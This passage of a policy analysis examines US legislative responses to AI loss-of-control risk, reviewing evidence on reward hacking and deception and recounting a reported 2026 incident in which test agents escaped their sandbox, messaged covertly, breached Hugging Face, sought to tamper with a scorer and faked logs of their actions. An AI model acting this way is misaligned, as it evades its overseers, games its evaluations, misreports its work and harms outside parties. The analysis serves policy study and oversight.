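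| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get a result | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The label covers cases with very different evidence. Goal misgeneralisation rests on a single study, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in it may have been random or inconsistent. The evidence on reward hacking is better. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to cheat in, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had taught them to do. They did so in less than 1% of attempts, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

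No study got a reasonable score for external validity. Lynch and colleagues (2025), for example, put 16 models into simulated crises in which a model could keep its goal only by acting harmfully. A model that misbehaves there may be protecting itself or just solving the puzzle it was given. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation, citing Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compare such studies with the ape language research of the 1970s.

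The grades are somewhat unreliable. All three scorers agreed on 60% of the scores, and one standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. Another measure, designed for cases like this one where most scores fall in the same category, gave 0.67. On the other hand, the studies were chosen partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. If this biased the sample towards alarming findings, the weak overall result is more telling.

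### What the summer of 2026 adds

None of this covers the incidents of summer 2026. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the systems they examine date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their paper cannot be cited as an assessment of the Hugging Face breach.

The breach bears on the weakest part of the evidence because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, which makes it harder to dismiss their behaviour as a product of an artificial setting. But a single incident shows only that such behaviour can happen, not how often it does or whether the agents' faked logs amount to strategic deception. The breach also has no obvious bearing on persuasion, and an agent that gets into other computers has not necessarily copied itself there.

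Hawley and Blumenthal went further in a September letter urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts concerning the ability of these agents to wreak havoc" on computer infrastructure. That is a fair claim about hacking, but the ability to hack is different from the ability to resist shutdown. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, relied on this difference when he told NBC News that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The breach casts doubt on his claim that AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own, but not on his claim that they can be shut down. Gates concludes that policymakers should require monitoring rather than a kill switch, whereas Lieu and Moran want the shutdown power in place before anyone needs it.

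### Acting on weak evidence

Uuk and colleagues interpret their findings differently than a sceptic would, appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. They recommend "sustained investment in evaluation capacity, not dismissal of the risk nor short-term alarm", along with incident reporting and independent testing. Testing costs the country some money even if the danger turns out to be small, but it may reveal a large danger in time.

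They also doubt that evidence about the most dangerous properties can ever get much better. A realistic test of whether an AI system can escape, copy itself and evade its pursuers would have to give it a chance to do so, and no responsible laboratory would. A legislator who waits for strong evidence could therefore still be waiting when disaster happens. But the argument is also a problem for those who make it, because if nobody can safely run the test, nobody can refute the warning either, and a legislature could end up regulating a danger that doesn't exist with no way of finding out.

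Uuk and colleagues themselves warn regulators that precautions against loss of control could divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them. They point out that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity.

Weak evidence is a good reason for the testing programme in S. 2938 and for compulsory incident reports, since both would produce the missing evidence, but it is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders would still put the burden of proof on developers, but his position depends on how bad he thinks the worst case is, which studies of current models can't settle.

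### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Some critics would accept strict regulation but object to its focus. They say AI already helps employers and landlords discriminate and governments watch people, while politicians discuss machines that don't exist. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent this school. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and wants those communities to be able to refuse a harmful system even when it works.

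The objection has some force because legislators have limited time, and time spent on a hearing about rogue agents can't be spent on biased lending. The two dangers can also call for different experts. A committee worried about extinction invites people who test frontier models, and they may know little about housing law. Oldenburg and Papyshev claim that stories about existential risk shift governance towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. But they analysed one text from each of three camps and did not study any legislature, so their claim is only a hypothesis about what happens to laws.

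Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from the technology's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, they ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different dangers.

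Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than existential risk did. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that talk of extinction makes them worry less about discrimination. It can't show what years of such headlines would do.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also tested members of the public, not legislators, so they don't show whether concern about catastrophe crowds out other subjects in a legislature. A committee chair has to choose which bill to schedule, while a voter can worry about two things at once.

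Legislators have continued to propose laws about present harms. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in 2024 to ban discriminatory algorithms and require tests before and after deployment. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced another in 2025 on automated decisions about jobs and housing. If such bills stall, talk of rogue AI is only one possible reason, since bills about rogue AI stall too. A single law can also address both concerns. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination and, through its rules on systemic risk, loss of control.

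### Who gains from the warnings

Other critics suspect that AI companies promote fear of AI because it benefits them. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors. Executives may also rather discuss a hypothetical takeover than the harm their products have already done, and large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all agreed publicly that AI development should slow down, which gave these critics more grounds for suspicion.

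Trump is suspicious of AI executives because he finds it incredible that they would ask for rules that could ruin them, whereas the critics think the executives want rules because they would profit. The same rule can't both ruin and enrich them, so reading the bills makes more sense than guessing at motives. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which would be surprising if they were trying to keep out small competitors. But it would also spare them some state regulation, and the critics' suspicion seems reasonable on that point.

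A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but thinks people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Discounting everyone who stands to gain would also mean discounting people on the other side, such as Trump. The New Republic reports from his financial disclosures that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.

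### Terms for a law

Trump has come closest to stating what AI legislation he would accept. Asked in November whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety legislation, he said "Absolutely", and added that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it's unclear what level of safeguards he has in mind. His terms matter most because he can veto whatever the new Democratic Congress passes, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto". A duty that applied equally to Chinese developers would meet his condition most easily, but Congress can't impose one without China's agreement. A reporting rule with low compliance costs might also meet it.

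Cruz's plan suggests he would accept a light federal law, especially if it replaced state rules and let companies apply for waivers. Johnson objects to overly burdensome regulation, so he might accept some regulation, though he has not said how much.

By the standard of Uuk and colleagues, a sceptic about the evidence should start to change position if a sound study found, for example, strategic deception in realistic conditions not designed to provoke it. Such studies may be impossible for the worst cases, and well-documented incidents are the likeliest substitute, so sceptics have a reason to support compulsory incident reporting now. Gates already supports compulsory monitoring.

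Greer wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm, and wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected. The testing in S. 2938 would cover damage to civil liberties and jobs, but it would be classified, so those communities would probably see little of the results.

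## Whether incidents moved legislators

Legislators who distrust laboratory studies of AI can look instead at the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI and outside investigators have documented in unusual detail. Members of both parties cited it when they called for new laws. It is harder to show that the breach changed what these members did, because several of them had written their bills before they heard of it, and by September AI researchers and executives were also issuing warnings.

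### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, were involved in what followed. Most were copies of a single research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

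The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble began in May, when agents in training found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and some got onto the internet. One team at OpenAI saw examples of this in late May. The agents' activity crashed the system on 4 July. The security staff who rebuilt it did not realise that they were also erasing the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

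By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and were back online. They shared discoveries, split up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". On 10 July one of them found login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and passed them on. Within two days agents were running their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. About 700 agents joined this attack, and the whole group exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

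The agents obtained some private data and further login details. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets, as reported in Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI began shutting down the test after an alert on 19 July. It linked the test to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Some legislators have put the delay at about a week and others at nearly two weeks, probably because some count from the break-in and others from the new message board. The delay was nearly two months if counted from the first sighting in late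 May.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, checked part of this account. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and did not pay them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7–13 July. The company also limited them to how the agents behaved, so they could not examine whether its safeguards were adequate or how well it had investigated itself. Public knowledge of May and June, and of the later attack on OpenAI's own network, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

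### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents may not have regarded this as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

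The outside investigators found that most of the agents already had the answers they needed, because they had worked out a general way to cheat within about four hours. But some had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer. In a summary of the investigation with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for login details the group could use. OpenAI's August account largely matches these findings and says the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score", since the scorer never checked how they got their answers.

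People still disagree about how sinister the attack was. Some agents produced reasoning that recognised a problem, including one that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" during the attack before returning to its task. That is hard to reconcile with early reports that the models did not know they were hacking. But the investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, but the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents were trying out the technique as part of their effort to fool the scorer.

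OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and login details for the group. This is closer than cheating on a test to what people fear from AI with its own goals. But the evidence for why the agents did this comes from what the models wrote as they worked, which may be incomplete or inaccurate.

The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards made it harder to put the whole problem down to one careless company.

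### From disclosure to bill

Members of Congress acted soon after OpenAI's disclosure, but mostly on proposals they already had.

| Event | Legislative act | Days between | Did the proposal already exist? | Status at 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced, 23 July | 2 | Yes, in a draft dated 13 July | Not enacted; in House Homeland Security Committee |
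| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | FRONTIER Act introduced, 23 July | 2 | Yes, in a draft of 4 June | Not enacted; Trahan rewriting it |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act introduced, August | 11 to 41 | Unclear | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Stop Rogue AI Act announced, 9 September | 50 | Unclear | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Letter from Hawley and Blumenthal seeking a vote on S. 2938, reported 15 September | 56 | Yes, introduced 29 September 2025 | Not enacted; in Senate Commerce Committee |
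| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September | Senate talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, reported 10 September | A few | Yes, a revived bill | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched, 19 November | 121 | No | Operating |

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face breach. They had a text by 13 July, a week before that disclosure, so the breach cannot have shaped that text. Press coverage muddled the order of events. A news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said that the sponsors acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission, while the headline in Virtualization & Cloud Review wrongly placed the bill's introduction before the breach. The disclosure may have made the sponsors hurry, or they may have planned to introduce the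 bill that week anyway.

Another event, the Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, may have done more to shape the draft. In their press release, Lieu and Moran complain that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to do it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That would have given them a reason to write a proper shutdown power. Moran was also already interested in the subject, having introduced a bill in June that would make developers tell the Commerce Department within seven days about a model that tried to evade oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

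The FRONTIER Act has a similar history. The June draft it grew out of already had a part on governing frontier models, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes.

Two bills look more like responses to the breach, though neither deals with it very directly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the California Democrat George Whitesides and the North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan, would track how good AI systems are becoming at AI research. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* cites the breach after noting that the public does not always see a laboratory's most advanced systems. The breach is a fair example of that, since the main model was an internal one. But the agents were not improving themselves, and the worry about self-improvement predates the breach. Senator Jim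 Banks, an Indiana Republican, had raised it with the Trump administration by 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, is more closely connected to the breach. Its sponsors cited the breach as an example of AI launching a cyberattack without humans noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The guidelines might help organisations keep track of their agents, but following them would be voluntary.

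Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill, S. 2938, before the breach. When they introduced it, the case for it rested on what AI might do. In their letter a year later, Solender reports, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked real systems and concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The breach supports that conclusion fairly well, because OpenAI ran its own test and lost track of it. It gives less support to their claim that Congress could not "delay legislating" much longer, since they already thought legislation was necessary before the breach.

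On the same day, ten House members (seven Democrats and three Republicans) sent their leaders a letter about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents. They wrote that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" and asked the House to advance dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. The measures they pressed for included the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act and the CREATE AI Act, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. The first concerns AI's effects on the environment and the second concerns researchers' access to computing resources. Neither would do much to stop an agent from escaping. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

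### Warnings from inside the industry

Congress was quieter in August than in September, partly because members spend most of August away from Washington. By the time they returned, there was other alarming news about AI besides the breach. OpenAI and METR had published their reports on 26 August. In the second week of September Coxon resigned, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly voiced similar fears. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

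Reporters in Washington tended to credit these warnings for the burst of activity in September. Solender wrote that they had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals", including the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report on Senate talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the senators' bill.

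These talks matter more than most of the other activity because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the committee holding S. 2938. Cruz had favoured light regulation in 2025, so of the legislators covered here he comes closest to having changed course. The sources named a resignation, rather than the breach, as the main reason. But they were anonymous, and may have preferred to credit a researcher's conscience rather than an election.

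The warnings are difficult to separate from the breach, however. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for members in mid-September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton had been warning about AI for years, and Cotra had just helped investigate the breach, so members who attended would have heard about both the incident and the wider danger. The same phrase also recurred in responses to the breach. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in its August account. Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. The ten House members then told their leaders that Congress "may not receive another warning shot".

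Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) presents the letter as a response to both the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's later warnings. The breach may have frightened people inside the companies, who then frightened legislators. If so, the incident influenced legislators only because insiders explained what it meant.

The election, less than two months away, gave members another motive. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues for voters in his district. Many voters were angry about data centers, which have little to do with escaped agents. According to Crowell & Moring, an exit poll later found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll doesn't measure how many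 people were worried about losing control of AI.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

Even if the AI Kill Switch Act had been law in July as Lieu and Moran wrote it, it might not have covered the main model in the attack. OpenAI would seem to be a covered company, because it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million a year from them. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had never offered that model to customers.

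The bill's text is less definite than that. The condition about offering a system to others appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of "covered technology" mentions only the cost of the computing power. One could still read the bill as applying the company test to each model separately. But the revenue has to come from the year before, so under that reading no model could qualify in its first calendar year, and even GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt in July. A court would probably avoid that odd result. The research model would then count as covered technology if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, and OpenAI says it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

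The agents' conduct also seems to qualify, even though nobody died, nothing suggests $100 million in damage, and there was no shutdown order for them to sabotage. They faked records of their own actions, which looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI did not intend for them to break into another company, so the breach would probably also meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

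The bill, however, excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym is a structured test, and OpenAI was still running it when the agents attacked Hugging Face. On the most natural reading, the breach would not have been a covered incident, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report it and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no power to respond. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, and the bill does define red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment". But it sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good counterargument.

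The earlier, less serious events fit the bill's terms better. In May the agents got round restrictions on communication and internet access during training, which is not obviously testing. If that counted as pursuing an unintended goal, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report what its staff saw in late May, and officials could have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack. This assumes that someone at the company would have recognised what staff saw as reportable, and the people in charge of the July response did not know about it.

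State officials said California's SB 53 did not require a report. The item that came closest to applying covers a model that deceives its developer. It seems less likely to apply after the outside investigation, because the investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

A shutdown order would also have added little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and began stopping them when it noticed what they were doing. Yet Lieu and Moran say in their press release that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach. In the same sentence they refer to future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", although OpenAI had not deployed its research model. They also say that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone rogue. OpenAI had named that model in its first statement, but Greenblatt later attributed roughly 5% of the activity to it.

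The sponsors need not have acted in bad faith. They wrote the exclusion before they knew about the breach, and it has a sensible purpose, since a company that had to report every failure in a test might avoid the toughest tests. But the episode shows that an incident can help a bill without resembling what the bill covers. People see from the breach that AI can escape, and few voters who hear "rogue AI" and "kill switch" together will read the definitions. The risk is that Congress passes the bill and believes it has dealt with cases like Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast was still asking in late November whether the bill would cover such an incident. An amendment could limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

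### Whether attention lasted

The House had little time to act in September, and its leaders shortened it. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The ten members' letter became public three days later, and Johnson then cancelled the last day of votes, so the recess began early and ran through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. In July, the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills split from the June draft, but Saxena reports that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

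The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed after the election, gave members a more permanent forum for the subject. Whitesides, Moran and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer lead it, and it has 26 other founding members. In Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), published four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the three leaders cite the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the reason Congress needs to understand the risks better. After another serious incident, the caucus plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members, and then to identify possible responses. It will also write and endorse bills, help members' offices find outside experts, and campaign publicly for AI safety.

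Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Six of the ten members who signed the September letter are in the caucus. The other caucus members, including seven Republicans, had not signed it, so interest appears to have spread beyond the original group. The caucus also includes members who want very different laws, such as Greg Casar, who would ban superintelligence, and Obernolte. Whitesides called a ban or doing nothing a "false choice", and Casar may find that position hard to campaign on.

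A caucus is an informal group, however, and can't hold a markup, send a bill to the floor or compel a company to attend a briefing. If a company had an embarrassing incident, the members would depend on what it chose to tell them, which was the problem they complained about in September. Foster and Lieu have also pushed for a select committee on AI, which would have subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled it out, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues.

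By then Congress was also dealing with a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which in November had revived a push for stricter controls on AI chip sales to China. Members of both parties wanted to add such controls to the annual defence bill. Crowell & Moring identified chip exports as the area where Congress might act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

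Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that his kill switch bill could pass that session, but it was still in committee on 26 November. House Democrats have since made him chair of their caucus, so he will help set the House's agenda from January. His new post may help the bill more than the breach did. He owes it to an election in which AI was only one issue, and to colleagues who had many reasons to vote for him.

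### Telling cause from coincidence

Sponsors' own explanations are weak evidence, because anyone promoting a bill has a reason to connect it with the news. Dates rule out some claims, as the draft of 13 July does, but they rarely prove others. If the breach moved legislators, one would expect a change in those who had shown no interest in the subject before. Lieu, Moran, Obernolte, Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal had all written bills or drafts already, so the caucus's Republican founders are a better group to examine. The useful comparison is between what each founder said about AI before 21 July and what they said between then and early September, when the insiders' warnings began. A founder who first spoke up in that period was probably reacting to the incidents, while one who waited until mid-September could have been reacting to many other things, including the polls.

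Even this test is imperfect, because a member persuaded in August had few chances to show it during the recess. Later incidents would be a better test. If another company disclosed a breach when there were no resignations and no election, and as many members responded, that would suggest that the incident was the cause.

Changes to the bills would be even better evidence, because a member can cite an incident without learning anything from it. Trahan's plan to widen incident reporting in the FRONTIER Act might reflect the breach, but it might equally reflect the new Democratic majority, which no longer has to settle for what Republicans will accept. The breach would be a clearer explanation if Lieu reintroduces the Kill Switch Act in January and its exclusion for structured testing no longer covers agents that escape from a test.

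## Whether alarming messages change what legislators and voters do

Every member of Congress heard about the Hugging Face breach at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the news changed anyone's mind. An experiment avoids this problem by sending a worrying message to randomly chosen legislators and comparing what they do with what the other legislators do. Political scientists have run few such experiments on legislators and AI, and none seems to have used a warning about losing control of AI. The rest of the evidence comes from surveys, social media and polls, and most of it concerns other worries about AI.

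### Three claims about alarm

Campaigners tend to assume that alarming messages lead to laws. Around the start of December 2026, the group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Some Republicans have already backed proposals to slow AI down, and the group's director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks more will follow as voters press them. He expects the position of those who still want to "let it rip" to "break dramatically", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

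A less hopeful view is that alarming messages get legislators' attention but have no further effect. Legislators read the warning, sign a letter or hold a hearing, and then go back to what they were doing. The letters and the new House caucus of autumn 2026 fit this view, but they could also be early steps toward a successful bill.

Alarm could also backfire by dividing the parties. If one party adopts the warning as its cause, the other may oppose bills it would otherwise have let through. This would matter a great deal in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, according to Lau and colleagues. A contested bill will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and at least eleven to override a veto.

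Advocates' messages have backfired in other fields. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) concluded that narratives can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, even though advocates generally learn that a good story makes officials care about a problem.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The largest experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI comes from two political scientists at Purdue University. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, practically all there are. The emails went out in late 2021 and invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. Chance decided which of three kinds of content an office received:

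- a narrative, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the mistaken arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition software;
- expert information, meaning more neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet;
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Each kind of email had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects, for six emails in all. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

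Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat these results as a tie. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well. In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff add that this held regardless of party. That is slight evidence against the idea that alarm divides legislators, since one might expect a story about a wrongful arrest to appeal mainly to Democrats.

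These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many engaged with the control email. If the three kinds of content went to equal numbers of offices, each reached about 2,430. If 2% of the control offices engaged, or about 49, a 34% increase would mean about 17 more offices and a 28% increase about 14 more. If 10% engaged, the gains would be about 83 and 68. In both cases, the great majority of offices that received a story would not have engaged with it.

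Clicking on a link also doesn't show that a legislator will vote for a bill. An aide may have clicked, and a legislator may attend a webinar to learn how to argue against regulation. Another weakness of the comparison is that the control email offered less. Someone mildly curious about AI would rather open a story or a fact sheet than read about a think tank. Part of the increase may therefore come from giving people something they wanted to read, which would explain why dry facts did nearly as well as stories.

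The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many legislators had hardly thought about AI. Offices in states with little previous AI legislation engaged more than others, so the same emails might get less engagement today. The example narratives are worrying, but neither is about a machine that its makers can't stop. Schiff and Schiff designed the experiment to compare stories with facts, not frightening messages with calm ones.

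Who tells the story may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of randomised trials of emails about substance use. Lawmakers' offices clicked more when the sender described a personal experience, but telling someone else's story didn't help and sometimes hurt. If that carries over to AI, an employee who has just resigned from a laboratory may be a more effective messenger than a think tank describing the resignation. But in the AI experiment, narratives did at least as well as facts, even though the story about Robert Williams was also someone else's.

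*Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan) reports that constituents' emails in favour of smoke-free workplace bills in New Hampshire raised state legislators' support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. The AI emails came from a think tank rather than from people who could vote the legislator out, and they asked only for an hour at a webinar rather than support on a particular bill. We therefore can't infer from them whether a legislator who fears losing control of AI would vote differently.

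### Whether Congress follows the public

Alarm might also reach legislators indirectly, if politicians respond to alarm among the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this pattern on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to sort these by whether they mentioned innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, or competition with other countries, and a tweet could fall into more than one category.

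The public and Congress can both tweet more about a subject because it is becoming popular, without either influencing the other. Schiff therefore used a model that accounted for the resemblance between each week's tweets and those of earlier weeks. He tested whether Congress tweeted more than its own recent record would predict in weeks when the public tweeted a lot. The table shows what happened when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a number usually varies. The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

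| Subject of tweets | Average congressional tweets per week | Extra congressional tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had little influence on the public in return. When Congress tweeted more about AI, public tweets rose by only 2.4%. Schiff also ran a model that included the newspaper and tested whether public tweets in one week predicted congressional tweets over the following two weeks, and found similar results. He concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic aspects, but not on ethics or foreign competition.

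The conclusion about ethics is less secure than the one about innovation. With a p-value of 0.149, the data are too noisy to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as the one for innovation. Schiff says the public could have some influence on ethical questions, now or later. He also warns against treating any of these results as proof of causation, partly because his models leave out elections and focusing events, both of which Congress had within four months in 2026.

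The effects are small in absolute terms as well. An unusually busy week of public discussion was associated with one or two more tweets from the whole of Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI also don't represent voters as a whole, since many presumably work in technology or invest in it.

Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half of them, while among the public it rose only from 5–6% to about 8%. Members of Congress evidently picked up their concern from someone other than the public, perhaps experts, campaigners or the press. A warning about losing control of AI could reach legislators the same way, before most voters had heard it, as the private briefings and the letters from AI employees in September 2026 did. Schiff can't test this directly because he didn't count AI safety as a separate subject. He notes that it became prominent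 only later.

### How AI becomes partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, may help explain how alarm could divide the parties. It studies state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was still new to most of them, by surveying legislators and tracing how three states passed four sets of rules on AI. It suggests that a new issue can become partisan in four ways: through how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older policy area it gets attached to.

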